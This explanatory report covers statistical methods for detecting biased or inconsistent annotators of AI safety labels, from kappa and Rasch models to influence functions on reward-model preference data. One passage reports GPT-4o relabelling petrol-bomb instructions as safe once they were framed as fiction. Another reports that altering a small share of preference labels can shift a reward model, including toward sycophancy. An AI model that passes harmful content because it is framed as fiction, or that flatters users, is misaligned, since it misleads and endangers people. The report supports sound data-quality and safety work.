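Kappa measures whether two people single out the same items. When every item deserves the same label, there are no items to single out, and annotators differ only through their mistakes. Kappa therefore depends on how common each label is as well as on how reliable the annotators are, which statisticians call the prevalence effect. For two annotators who are always 95% accurate, kappa is 0.81 when half the items are unsafe, 0.45 when 5% are, and 0 when all or none are. A buyer who required a kappa of at least 0.6 in every class would reject accurate work wherever unsafe items were very rare or very common.

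Within a class, raw agreement is the better measure, as long as the buyer compares annotators with others who worked on that class. With five labels per item, two annotators share only about two items in each class, so the buyer should compare each person's 100 labels with the 400 that others gave the same items. An ordinary annotator would match about 90.5% of those 400, give or take 2 percentage points, and the biased one about 54.5%.

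A buyer who wants to compare classes with different mixes of items can use AC1, which the statistician Kilem Gwet designed to avoid kappa's problem. AC1 uses kappa's formula but estimates chance agreement as 2 × π × (1 − π), where π is the average share of items that the two annotators call unsafe. This estimate shrinks as one label becomes more dominant, so annotators who agree on nearly everything get a high score.

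The share of items that each annotator calls unsafe is even simpler to calculate. In the target class it is 95% for an ordinary annotator and 55% for the biased one. This comparison doesn't require any two people to label the same item, only that the supplier assigns items at random. It also shows the direction of a bias, which agreement doesn't. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), AC1 among three experienced annotators was 0.62, and it fell to 0.22 in the next round, when a new annotator joined two of them. The newcomer's AC1 with the other two was only 0.08 and 0.11, because the newcomer found stigma in 66.7% of the items, while the others found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. That bias affected enough of the work to show in the overall figures, but the buyer in the example contract has to calculate the figures separately for each class.

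Agreement between honest raters also varies from class to class. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), a test of language models in psychiatry, had two psychiatrists assign diagnoses to the same case notes. Of the cases that at least one psychiatrist diagnosed as moderate recurrent depression, both gave that diagnosis in 92.4%. For unspecified dementia, the figure was only 62.8%. If agreement varies as much between safety classes, it needs a separate threshold for each class, as known-answer tests do.

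Kappa's one use in a class like the target class is to reveal a shared rule. Suppose several annotators pass the same 44 or so of the 100 items and otherwise make the usual 5% of errors. Kappa between any two of them would be about 0.81, compared with zero between two ordinary annotators. Such a cluster deserves attention, but the buyer needs known answers to tell whether its members share a bias or noticed that some items in the class are safe while everyone else flagged the whole topic.

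### Agreement within and between groups

Prabhakaran and colleagues examined whether people with similar backgrounds judge safety alike. They calculated alpha within each group and a comparable measure for pairs of one member and one outsider. Dividing the first by the second gives a ratio above 1 if members agree with one another more than with outsiders.

To see which results might be due to chance, the researchers shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters many times and recalculated the results each time. A real group's result counts as unusual only if it is more extreme than nearly all the results for random groups of the same size. This method suits the data better than standard tests, which assume independent observations, because each rater contributed 350 ratings.

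| Group (number of raters) | Alpha within group | Agreement with outsiders | Ratio | Share choosing the group's most popular label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men (9) | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 | 83.5% |
| Latine women (12) | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 | 74.5% |
| White women (16) | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 | 70.2% |
| Asian women (9) | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 | 63.3% |
| All White raters (25) | 0.145 | 0.159 | 0.91 | 74.4% |
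| All Asian raters (21) | 0.145 | 0.166 | 0.87 | 67.5% |

Neither age nor gender alone made a significant difference, but combinations of race and gender did. Only the ratio for White men remained significant after correcting for the number of groups tested, and it is based on just nine raters. Asian women agreed more with raters outside their group than with one another, so the category "Asian women" poorly describes whatever made their judgements differ.

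The two bottom rows show the prevalence effect in real data. White and Asian raters had the same alpha, the lowest of the five racial groups. But White raters agreed more than any other group when agreement was measured by the share who chose the group's most popular label. White men called conversations safe nearly three times as often as unsafe, and when one label is that common, people match often and alpha discounts most of the matches. Prabhakaran and colleagues suspect that alpha overcorrects here. Someone could therefore use the same labels to report that White raters agreed unusually well or unusually badly.

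Homan and colleagues studied how readily people call a conversation unsafe. This differs from agreement, since two groups can flag the same number of conversations but choose different ones. They used a statistical model that accounts for each rater's general strictness and for how alarming each conversation is. Across 1,340 conversations, race alone made little clear difference, but combinations of race and gender again mattered. The model estimated that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were considerably more likely than White raters to report a problem.

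Differences on single items can be much larger. In the lynching conversation, 70% of Black raters but only 36% of White raters saw the content as unsafe. Homan and colleagues chose it as an illustration, so we can't infer from it how common such gaps are, but it shows how much a small panel's makeup can matter. A majority of five raters will say unsafe about 25% of the time if each has a 36% chance of saying so, and about 84% of the time if each has a 70% chance.

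A buyer could run the shuffling test with annotators grouped by training cohort or supervisor instead of by demographic group. If the members of a cohort agree with one another far more than with outsiders, they have probably learned their own version of the policy.

### Checking annotators against themselves

An annotator who has low agreement with other people could hold a different view or no view. Ghafouri and colleagues propose to tell these apart by asking the same person twice. They draw on decades of survey research in which people gave nearly random answers when an interviewer repeated a political question months later.

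They found similar behaviour in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies out of 100. One annotator scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a routine greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They also used ratings from *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each scored how harmful the same 150 prompts were. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's output by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown.

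Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of prompts in that dataset that asked for the same thing in different words. In 70.8% of 281 comparisons, a person's scores for the two prompts were within 15 points of each other, and in 16.7% they were more than 30 points apart. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, so a few of these gaps may reflect a real difference in meaning. Even so, some apparent disagreement between people is probably due to individuals scoring inconsistently.

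The cheapest version of the check repeats 5 to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that people don't answer from memory. The researchers recommend repeating at least 15 to 20 items per person and estimate that the check adds 5 to 10% to the cost.

In the example contract, repeating 5% of the work would mean 250 items per annotator, or five in each class. An ordinary annotator, whose errors are random, would contradict themselves on 9.5% of repeats (2 × 0.95 × 0.05), or about 24 of the 250. If the biased annotator labels target-class items almost by coin toss, they will contradict themselves on 49.5% of the repeats in that class, which adds only two contradictions to the total. If they instead always try to pass the same kind of weapons question and slip 5% of the time, their rate will be 9.5%, the same as an ordinary annotator's. Ghafouri and colleagues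 acknowledge this limit.

The check is more useful after another test has flagged an annotator. The buyer could then ask that annotator to relabel 20 items from the suspect class. Someone who mislabelled 45% of the class through carelessness would contradict about ten of their earlier labels, while someone following a rule would contradict about two. A careless annotator needs supervision or different work, but if the annotator is consistent, the buyer needs to find out what other standard they are applying.

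### Whether to remove people who disagree

Many labelling projects treat low agreement as a problem to fix. The stigma researchers discussed their disagreements over several rounds, had them adjudicated and rewrote the guidelines. This is reasonable when a project has a written standard, because people who understand the same clear rule should mostly reach the same answer. A model can't learn a consistent rule from labels that follow several unstated ones.

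Li and colleagues argue that disagreement about harm contains information that is lost when ratings are averaged. To look for disagreement, they had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 prompts, ranging from harmless to plainly dangerous, and selected 150, favoring the middle of the range. People who had experienced more abuse online tended to give higher harm scores, while men and people with more education tended to give lower ones. Traits also interacted; for example, political differences were larger among people who had experienced more online abuse.

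These patterns are systematic, but raters' traits accounted for only 2.3% of the variation in scores, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits. Features of the prompts accounted for 27.3%. Li and colleagues point out that most of the variation was between prompts, which limits how much traits could explain. Nobody scored the same prompt twice, so the study can't show that the remaining disagreement reflects values. The prompts were also deliberately chosen to be borderline, so ordinary safety work should produce less disagreement.

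*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found principled disagreement among specialists too. It attributes experts' differences over the safety of mental-health chatbots to different clinical philosophies, which averaging cannot reconcile. If this is right, hiring better-qualified annotators won't eliminate all disagreement.

Ghafouri and colleagues agree that values differ, but they want developers to check whether people hold a stable opinion before deciding how to represent it. Their own results show why developers shouldn't automatically filter out inconsistent raters. When they split the PluriHarms raters in half by consistency, the more consistent half scored prompts 13 points more harmful on average, so removing the less consistent raters would have made the labels stricter. They also found no demographic or psychological trait that predicted inconsistency well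 enough to screen for it in advance.

The filter probably changes the majority verdict on fewer prompts than the 18.6% given in the paper's summary. In the detailed results, the researchers repeatedly drew panels of five raters. Drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The total of 28 is close to 18.6% of the prompts, but a buyer would use only the more consistent half. Similarly, the 13 points are the gap between the two halves, so dropping one half would move the overall average by only six or seven points.

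Their measure of inconsistency in this analysis also has a problem. They compared the spread of a person's scores on all the prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, with the spread of that person's scores on random sets of prompts, rather than using repeated items. But Li and colleagues had designed the prompts to differ in how harmful they were. Someone who carefully separates a request for help from a request for dangerous instructions will have a wide spread within the theme, while someone who gives 90 to anything that mentions self-harm will look perfectly consistent. The filter may therefore have removed some of the most discerning raters, which could also explain why the remaining ones were stricter.

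Whether to remove raters who disagree with the majority depends largely on what the buyer asked them to do. Li and colleagues told raters to rely on their own values, so no score could be wrong, and removing dissenters would misrepresent the group. If a buyer instead asks raters to apply a labelling policy, a dissenting label is an error wherever the policy determines the label. Where it doesn't, removing dissenting labels would let the majority decide the question without anyone noticing.

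The buyer cannot tell from measures of agreement which of these situations applies. Suppose that 40 honest annotators in the example contract read the policy permissively and, like the biased annotator, pass 45% of the target class. A test based on agreement would flag all 41. Relabelling wouldn't separate the biased annotator from the others, because all of them would be consistent. If the buyer dismissed all 41 and discarded their work, it would lose 205,000 labels, a fifth of the contract, to remove one biased person. Setting aside only their labels in the target class would remove 4,100, and the buyer could then examine which items they passed and whether the policy's wording gave them a reason.

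## Learning each annotator's own safety rule from their labels

To find out why 41 annotators passed the same kind of item, a buyer could fit a small, readable model to each annotator's labels, as Oesterling and colleagues did for the DICES raters. This is faster than reading the 4,100 labels the annotators gave in that class. Each of these annotator policy models predicts what one annotator will call unsafe, and the buyer can read its rules and compare them with another annotator's. The method requires no extra work from annotators, and it may reveal a bias that spans several of the buyer's own classes.

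### From labels to rules

The method starts with a vocabulary of concepts. Oesterling and colleagues had GPT-4o list the safety-relevant words and phrases in texts from the BeaverTails dataset. They removed near-duplicates, clustered the rest and had GPT-4o name each cluster. For example, "bullets" and "gunpowder" became "ammunition". This left 483 concepts.

Next, a program tags each text with the concepts it contains. An embedding model turns the text and every concept into lists of numbers, and the program keeps the concepts whose numbers are most similar to the text's, about ten per text on average. The tags record only what a text mentions, such as weapons, and not whether the mention is harmful, because annotators may disagree about that.

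The last step is to fit a model to each annotator's labels, and Oesterling and colleagues tried two kinds. Non-negative logistic regression gives every concept a weight of zero or more. The model adds the weights of the concepts in a text, and a higher total means the annotator is more likely to call the text unsafe. In the model of GPT-4o's own labels, "weaponry" had a weight of 1.328, which multiplies the odds of an unsafe label by about 3.8. "Instruction" had a weight of 0.274, which multiplies them by about 1.3.

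The other kind of model is a list of rules, and it predicts an unsafe label if any rule applies. Each rule is a single concept or several joined by "and". GPT-4o's list included one rule with "weaponry" alone and another that combined "substances" with "drug consumption methods".

Both kinds treat a text as safe unless some concept counts against it, and no concept can make a text safer. Oesterling and colleagues wanted to avoid meaningless rules, such as one that labels a text safe because it mentions food.

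They tested the method with five language models as annotators, on the part of BeaverTails about drugs and weapons and on WildGuardMix, another safety dataset. The table gives the accuracy of the fitted models on texts not used for fitting, and the share of each annotator's unsafe labels that the rules caught.

| Annotator | BeaverTails: regression accuracy | BeaverTails: rule accuracy | BeaverTails: unsafe labels caught by rules | WildGuardMix: regression accuracy | WildGuardMix: rule accuracy | WildGuardMix: unsafe labels caught by rules |
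|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 82% | 83% | 78% | 74% | 76% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 81% | 75% | 74% | 77% | 62% |
| Qwen2-7B | 73% | 71% | 53% | 79% | 79% | 48% |
| Qwen3-4B | 76% | 73% | 47% | 79% | 80% | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81% | 80% | 72% | 77% | 77% | 55% |
| The dataset's own human labels | 90% | 91% | 88% | 76% | 77% | 62% |

With regression, three of the five language models reached an accuracy above 80% on BeaverTails and none did on WildGuardMix, although the paper's summary claims an accuracy above 80%. The lists of rules also missed between 22% and 53% of the texts that an annotator had called unsafe, which matters a great deal to a buyer who wants to know what an annotator lets through.

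### Editing texts to test the models

A model can predict an annotator's labels well by relying on concepts that merely tend to appear alongside the ones the annotator cares about. To check for this, Oesterling and colleagues gave GPT-4o the fitted model, a text the annotator had called unsafe, and the text's concepts. They asked GPT-4o for the smallest edit that would make the model predict "safe", then had the annotator label the edited text. If the annotator also changed its label, the model was probably relying on concepts the annotator cared about.

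A large share of the edits changed the annotator's label, and the fitted model and the annotator agreed on most of the edited texts. Rule lists did better for the GPT annotators, and regression did better for the Qwen ones.

Some of this agreement was easy to reach. One edit changed advice on shipping a bomb into advice on shipping a gift, which almost any annotator would label safe. Another left instructions for a petrol bomb unchanged but added a note that they were fictional, and GPT-4o changed its label from unsafe to safe.

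The petrol bomb example suggests that GPT-4o is lenient towards harmful content presented as fiction. The fitted models can't represent this leniency, because it requires a concept that makes a text safer. The vocabulary also has no concept for fictional or hypothetical requests, although it includes "artistic expression" and "entertainment media".

The editing test also starts only from texts the annotator flagged. A buyer looking for leniency could reverse it by taking items an annotator reliably flags, adding a suspected excuse such as a fictional setting, and checking whether the annotator now passes them.

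### Two annotators with known leniencies

Oesterling and colleagues also tested whether their method could recover a leniency they had created. They simulated two annotators by instructing GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe (Alice) or drugs as safe (Bob). They then fitted a model to each annotator's labels and compared the concepts the two models used.

Alice's model relied on concepts related to drugs and Bob's on concepts related to weapons. These were the only concepts left after the researchers removed the ones both models used. The method had therefore identified where each annotator was lenient from the labels alone.

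This was an easy test in several ways. Alice's leniency covered all weapons, whereas a narrow bias might cover only instructions for printed guns. Alice and Bob were also copies of one language model with opposite instructions, so almost any difference between them came from those instructions, whereas two people would differ in many other ways. The experiment had only one annotator of each kind. Oesterling and colleagues don't report how often their method would find a lenient annotator in a workforce or wrongly single out an ordinary one.

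### Why a missing rule is hard to notice

An annotator who is too strict has an extra rule, and a buyer can look up the texts it applies to and decide whether they are unsafe. A missing rule, which makes an annotator too lenient, is harder to notice. Alice's model listed only drug concepts, so a buyer who read that list alone would have to think of weapons independently to notice that they were absent. Comparing it with Bob's model, which included weapon concepts, made the gap visible.

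Rules can also be missing for reasons unrelated to leniency. On BeaverTails, the regression models give "weaponry" similar weights for GPT-4o (1.328) and Qwen3-4B (1.125), and it is Qwen3-4B's second-highest weight. Yet only GPT-4o's list of rules includes "weaponry", which makes Qwen3-4B look lenient on weapons. Qwen3-4B's rules catch only 47% of its unsafe labels, so many of the things it labels unsafe have no rule.

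Overlapping concepts cause a similar problem. The vocabulary has separate entries for "weapons", "weaponry", "firearms" and "ammunition", so the models of two annotators who apply the same policy may use different entries. When Oesterling and colleagues compared demographic groups in DICES, they found that some of the rules that appeared in only one group's model were just alternative descriptions of conversations on which both groups agreed.

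For the DICES raters, the researchers built a separate vocabulary of 54 concepts, which covered the chatbot's behaviour as well as the subject of the conversation. They fitted one list of rules to each rater's labels and another to the expert labels, then looked for rules that appeared only in the rater's list. They used these rules to find the raters who had misunderstood the task or read the policy differently from the experts.

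In all the examples the researchers give, the rater was stricter than the experts. That follows from the method, because a rule that only the rater has can only add unsafe labels. Yet when the raters' majority differed from the experts, it was usually more lenient. To find lenient raters, they would have had to look for expert rules that a rater lacked.

With only 350 conversations, some of the rules may also fit the labels by chance. The rule behind the disagreement over tea for a cough joins four concepts, and 54 concepts can form 316,251 combinations of four, so some will match almost any small set of labels. Oesterling and colleagues refitted their regression models 1,000 times on samples of the data and found that the uncertainty in the weights was mostly low. But they did this for demographic groups, whose labels combine many people's judgements, not for individual raters.

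### Rules in the example contract

Suppose one concept is present in exactly the 100 items in the target class of the example contract. An ordinary annotator calls 95 of them unsafe, so the rule "unsafe if this concept is present" predicts 95 labels correctly. The biased annotator calls 55 unsafe, so the rule predicts 55 of that annotator's labels correctly, which is still more than the 45 that predicting "safe" for all 100 would get right. A method that minimises mistakes would therefore keep the rule for both annotators, and comparing their rules would show no difference.

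The rule normally disappears only if an annotator passes more than half of the class, as Alice did. An annotator who flags most weapons but passes printed guns has a rule with an exception, and these models can't express exceptions. They might instead learn separate rules for the other kinds of weapon, if the vocabulary has suitable concepts.

Comparing only which concepts have a positive weight would also miss the bias, because the concept's weight is still positive for the biased annotator. If ordinary annotators call 5% of safe items unsafe, the weight would be about 5.9 for an ordinary annotator and 3.1 for the biased one, so the buyer has to compare the sizes of the weights to see the difference.

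A more direct approach is to count how many of the items labeled unsafe in the reference but safe by the annotator contain each concept. The reference could be expert labels, or the majority vote if the buyer doesn't think the majority shares the bias. The biased annotator would have about 115 such items, 45 of them (39%) from the target class. For an ordinary annotator, about 5 out of 75 (7%) would come from that class. If the buyer has correct labels for 100 unsafe items per concept, testing 483 concepts instead of 50 classes would raise the strict threshold for a flag only from 18 errors to 19.

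At this point the method is another test of error rates, but with classes drawn from the content of the texts. This is useful when the buyer's own classes are badly drawn, because concepts such as "homemade creation" and "firearms" may match a bias better than a broad weapons class. Someone still has to read the items afterwards, since the models show what annotators disagree about but not why, as Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge.

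### Differential rater functioning

Researchers in educational testing have long dealt with a similar problem, called differential rater functioning, in which an examiner marks one group of students more harshly than another. Their methods measure leniency in a particular category as a separate number, so a buyer doesn't have to infer it from something missing.

Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, applied these methods to hate speech. They used about 50,000 social media comments that some 10,000 annotators had rated on ten questions, such as whether a comment was insulting or called for violence. The underlying statistical model, a many-facet Rasch model, separates the influence of the comment, the question and the annotator on each answer. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, write it with an extra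 term for the class of comment:

ln(probability of answer k ÷ probability of answer k − 1) = θₙ − δᵢ − αⱼ − τₖ − βⱼₘ

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that an annotator chooses one answer instead of the next less hateful one, for example "strongly agree" instead of "agree". On the right:

- θₙ is how hateful comment n is.
- δᵢ is the difficulty of question i. It is higher for genocide than for disrespect, because a comment must be more hateful to earn a "yes".
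- αⱼ is annotator j's general threshold. A high value means that the annotator flags less, although both papers call this "severity".
- τₖ is how hard it is to reach answer k from the answer below it.
- βⱼₘ is the change in annotator j's threshold for comments in class m. A positive value means that the annotator is more lenient in this class than in general.

To test whether an annotator treats a class differently, the analyst divides βⱼₘ by its standard error. A result above about 2 or below about −2 is statistically significant at the 5% level for a single test. The analyst can also test all the β terms together with a chi-square test.

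Without the β term, the model averages a narrow bias into the annotator's general threshold. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020), which introduced the hate speech dataset, used this simpler model. In the example contract, the simpler model would raise the biased annotator's threshold by only about 0.17, which multiplies the odds of an unsafe label by 0.84 across all classes.

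The β term makes the bias easy to detect. There is only one question with two possible answers, so δ and τ are constants. In the target class, the odds of an unsafe label are 19 to 1 for an ordinary annotator and 1.22 to 1 for the biased one. β is the natural logarithm of the ratio between these odds, which is about 15.5, so β is about 2.74. With 100 labels in the class, and assuming the other terms are known, the standard error of β is about 0.2. Dividing β by its standard error gives a test statistic of nearly 14, far above the threshold of about 4.4 that a buyer would require when testing all 10,000 combinations of annotator and class. An equally biased annotator with only six labels in the class would score about 3.3 and go undetected.

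### What the method found among people and language models

Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues asked whether annotators react more strongly to hate speech about their own racial group. They avoid the word "bias" because they don't think such comments have one true rating. They fitted the model to ratings from 4,276 Black and white annotators, once for comments about Black people and once for comments about white people, keeping question difficulty fixed. They then subtracted one threshold from the other for each annotator.

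For the median Black annotator, the odds of choosing a more hateful answer were 1.42 times as high when a comment was about Black people. For the median white annotator, the odds ratio was 0.97. A ratio of 1.42 would raise a 50% chance of choosing the more hateful answer to 59%, which is a modest effect compared with the ratio of 15.5 in the example contract.

The researchers also estimated a β term for every annotator and each of the two classes, but most of these terms were not statistically significant. The dataset has 27,019 ratings of comments in these classes, an average of at most six comments per annotator, so the tests had little power.

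Sachdeva and colleagues then looked only at terms with a p-value below 0.1. With two terms for each of 4,276 annotators, about 855 terms could fall below that threshold by chance. In this subset, white annotators still tended to be less sensitive to comments about Black people. This supports the finding about the groups, but it doesn't show that any particular annotator treats the two classes differently. When an annotator's result is significant, the researchers suggest examining that person's labels before deciding whether to intervene.

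*Rating the Raters* had far more data on each annotator, because its annotators were nine language models. Each model answered the ten questions about 5,990 comments that targeted 14 groups. Sachdeva and Boudol used earlier human ratings to fix the scores of the comments and the difficulty of the questions, then estimated 126 β terms, one for each combination of model and group.

Of these, 82 were significant, compared with about 13 expected by chance even at the 10% level. All nine models had a lower threshold for comments about Muslims, so they flagged those comments more readily than their general thresholds would predict. Most had a higher threshold for comments about gay people, and a list of rules can hide this kind of leniency.

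A buyer could use expert labels to set the items' scores. Otherwise, leniency shared by all the annotators would lower those scores and leave β near zero.

Annotators should also all use the same form. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, four of the nine models flagged significantly less. The largest change was in GPT-OSS 120B, whose odds of choosing the more hateful answer fell by nearly half. If a supplier gave annotators different versions of a form, some annotators could look lenient because of the layout.

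In both studies, the class of each comment had to be known in advance. Psychometricians have also developed versions of these methods that estimate the classes from the ratings, which would suit a buyer who doesn't know which classes to check. But estimating the classes as well as the bias generally requires more data.

### Judging annotators by their own consistency

Dutta, Pandita and colleagues (2025), in *ARTICLE*, also learn from each annotator's past labels, but they do so to find inconsistent annotators. They give a language model ten of an annotator's labels as examples and ask it to predict the rest. If it predicts badly, they treat the annotator as unreliable. One annotator they flagged had called "Can't wait to see you guys" offensive and an obscene comment inoffensive.

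The method scores predictions by F1, which combines the share of predicted offensive labels that are correct with the share of the annotator's offensive labels that the model predicts. Dutta and colleagues tried several cut-offs and favoured 0.45, which kept about 70% of annotators in one dataset of offensive comments and 55% in another. The same rates would remove 60 to 90 of the 200 annotators in the example contract, nearly all of them unbiased.

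The scores can be based on very little evidence. In one of the datasets, annotators rated comments in sets of 20, so the score for someone who rated a single set depends on ten predictions. The researchers acknowledge that the method is less reliable for people with few labels.

After removing the inconsistent annotators, they used Mistral-7B, a language model, to predict the combined labels of each group (Democrats, Republicans and independents). Its predictions were more accurate than when they selected annotators with CrowdTruth, an older method based on agreement with other annotators. For Democrats, the F1 score was 0.70 instead of 0.67 on one dataset and 0.62 instead of 0.45 on the other. But they had also used Mistral-7B to select the annotators, removing those whose labels it predicted poorly, so some of the improvement came from dropping the labels that were hardest for it to predict.

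The choice of language model has a limited effect on which annotators appear less consistent. When different models were used to identify the less consistent half of the annotators, any two models' lists shared between 75% and 81% of the names, compared with 50% for two random halves.

Dutta and colleagues designed the method to keep annotators whose views are unusual but consistent, which includes someone who always passes the same kind of weapons question. Even if that person's labels in the target class were unpredictable, they would barely change the language model's F1 score. If the model always predicted the correct label under the policy, its score would be about 0.92 for an ordinary annotator in the example contract and 0.91 for the biased one, both far above the cut-off. Ten randomly chosen examples would also have only an 18% chance of including anything from the target class.

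Like relabelling, this method could be more useful once another test has flagged an annotator. The buyer could take the ten examples from the suspect class and have the language model predict the annotator's other 90 labels in that class. If the annotator consistently passes one kind of item, with slips on 5% of labels, a model that learned the rule could predict about 95% of those labels. If the annotator passed 45% of the items at random, even the best predictor would be right only about 55% of the time. Unlike relabelling, this check requires no further work from the annotator, but a poor score could also mean that the language model failed to learn the rule.

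## Tracing biased preference labels through the reward model

Most of the methods described so far group labels by annotator, which a buyer can't do if the supplier delivers the labels without the annotators' account numbers. The buyer can still examine how each label affects the model trained on it. This approach suits preference labels, because a choice between two replies can look reasonable by itself and still push a reward model's scores in the wrong direction. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is one of several papers to find that altering a small share of preference labels can change a reward model.

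### What an influence function measures

The direct way to measure a label's effect is to retrain the reward model without it. Doing this for every label in a dataset of 15,000 would take 15,000 training runs. An influence function instead estimates each label's effect from a single trained model. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used one to look for biased preference labels.

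The buyer first needs a trusted set, a small collection of comparisons whose labels it has good reason to believe. A label's influence is the rate at which the model's error on the trusted set would change if that label counted slightly more in training:

influence = −gᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

Here g describes how the error on the trusted set changes as each of the model's parameters changes, and gᵢ describes the same for the error on label i. H, the Hessian matrix, describes how sharply the training error curves, which determines how far a label moves the parameters. A positive influence means that the label makes the model worse on the trusted set.

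Suppose the model had only one parameter. Raising it increases the error on the trusted set at a rate of 3 and reduces the error on one label at a rate of 2, and the curvature is 4. The label's influence is −3 × (−2) ÷ 4 = 1.5. Giving this label more weight would raise the parameter, so the model would fit the label better but the trusted comparisons worse. The buyer can rank all the labels by influence and inspect those with the highest values.

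Real reward models are too large for the exact calculation. Min and colleagues adjusted about 42 million parameters of Llama-3-8B, an open language model, and used an approximation that avoids inverting H. They also compressed the 42 million numbers for each label into about 65,000. For 100,000 comparisons, the compression took 11 hours, and computing the influence scores then took 92 seconds. They acknowledge that the approximation may be less accurate for larger models.

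### Length bias and sycophancy in Anthropic-HH

Min and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic-HH, a public dataset in which people compared chatbot replies. They used the helpfulness comparisons, so their results don't directly measure how well the method works on safety labels.

They simulated two biases, each in a training set of 15,000 comparisons. For length bias, they reversed 6.56% of the labels to favour the longer reply. For sycophancy, the habit of favouring replies that flatter or agree with the user, they had two language models score the replies and then reversed 4.17% of the labels to favour the more sycophantic reply.

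The table compares influence scores with four other ways of ranking the labels. AUC is the probability that a reversed label ranks above an unreversed one, so random ranking gives 0.5. The other columns show the share of unreversed labels that each method left unflagged when the buyer set the threshold to catch 80% of the reversed ones.

| Method | Length: AUC | Length: cleared | Sycophancy: AUC | Sycophancy: cleared |
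|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence scores | 0.800 | 66% | 0.711 | 49% |
| Reward model's confidence in the label | 0.616 | 36% | 0.585 | 30% |
| Reward model's uncertainty between the replies | 0.589 | 33% | 0.533 | 28% |
| Distance from the trusted set (Mahalanobis) | 0.576 | 28% | 0.560 | 24% |
| Distance from the nearest trusted comparisons | 0.582 | 30% | 0.533 | 23% |

Influence scores also detected biased labels better than GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro did when asked which reply was more helpful. At the same false-alarm rate, the scores caught about 5 percentage points more of the length-biased labels than GPT-4o, and about 15 points more of the sycophantic ones.

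However, the researchers had not changed most of the labels that the method would flag. At the 80% threshold in the length experiment, a buyer would catch about 790 of the 984 reversed labels but also flag about 4,700 others, so only about one flag in seven would be correct. For sycophancy, about one in 16 would be correct.

The four baselines were also weak at detecting length bias, which is easy to measure. People preferred the longer reply in 57% of the dataset's validation comparisons. If the training comparisons had the same proportion, flagging every label that favoured the longer reply would give an AUC of about 0.69. Influence scores beat that rule, but none of the four baselines does.

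Some of the labels that the researchers did not change may already have been biased. To check, Min and colleagues trained a reward model on the original labels and selected the 100 comparisons whose labels had the most harmful influence. Four people, including two of the paper's authors, judged those comparisons and 100 random ones without seeing the original labels.

| Labels checked | Original label wrong | Original label right | Tie |
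|---|---|---|---|
| Length: 100 most harmful | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Length: 100 random | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Sycophancy: 100 most harmful | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Sycophancy: 100 random | 33 | 59 | 8 |

This is better evidence than the simulation, because the errors were real. For length, the method found wrong labels 3.6 times as often as random checking did. For sycophancy, the ratio was only 1.7, because a third of the random labels were wrong. The reviewers judged which reply was more helpful, so we can't tell from their answers whether length or flattery had swayed the original annotators. In both cases, more than a third of the top-ranked labels were right, so a buyer should review flagged labels before changing them.

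The researchers also automatically reversed the labels with the most harmful influence and retrained the model. In the length experiment, accuracy rose from 50% to 64% on comparisons where people preferred the shorter reply, but fell from 45% to 38% where they preferred the longer one. The model trained on the original labels was only about 49% accurate on the two groups combined, which is no better than guessing. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that automatic correction produces a better reward model.

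### What the trusted set has to contain

The trusted set can be small. Min and colleagues used 2,629 comparisons for length and 171 for sycophancy, but performance stopped improving at about 50 for length and 100 for sycophancy.

The choice of comparisons matters much more. For length, the trusted set consisted of validation comparisons in which people had preferred the shorter reply. When the researchers instead used comparisons in which people had preferred the longer reply, the AUC fell to 0.202, and the method ranked most of the reversed labels as more trustworthy than the rest. Both trusted sets contained ordinary annotators' labels, so the method measured agreement with whichever labels the researchers chose to trust. If those labels share a bias, the method will flag the honest annotators.

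The trusted comparisons should also resemble the ones the annotators label. With a trusted set from HelpSteer2, whose prompts are more varied and whose replies come from a newer model, the AUC for length bias was only 0.620.

In these experiments, the researchers knew which bias they were looking for and chose the trusted set to oppose it. A buyer looking for an unknown narrow bias needs a trusted set that covers every class. As with known-answer items, a random selection might include few comparisons from the target class or none. Even with a few, the other 49 classes would dominate the error used to compute the influence scores.

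The buyer can avoid this by keeping a separate trusted set for each class and computing a score from each one. This takes little extra computing because the compression happens only once. At 50 comparisons per class, experts would have to label 2,500, more than twice the 1,050 known-answer items in the strictest earlier design. But annotators never see the trusted comparisons, so the buyer doesn't have to disguise them or pay for test labels. Each set should include comparisons in which a tempting excuse, such as a fictional setting, seems to justify the wrong reply.

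Suppose the example contract were for preference labels with the same error rates, and the separate scores worked as well as they did for length bias. In the target class, the method would flag about 36 of an ordinary annotator's 100 labels, give or take 5, and about 54 of the biased annotator's. If the buyer already suspected that class and investigated anyone with 45 or more flags, they would catch the biased annotator 98% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 4%. If they instead tested all 10,000 combinations of annotator and class, the Bonferroni limit would raise the threshold to 59 flags and lower the chance of catching the biased annotator to about 21%.

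Without account numbers, the buyer can't count flags by person. It would have about 7,200 flagged labels to review in the target class. About 830 of them would be wrong, and only 36 of those would come from the biased annotator. Reviewing the flagged labels would improve the training data, but the buyer couldn't tell that one person had made more mistakes than the others.

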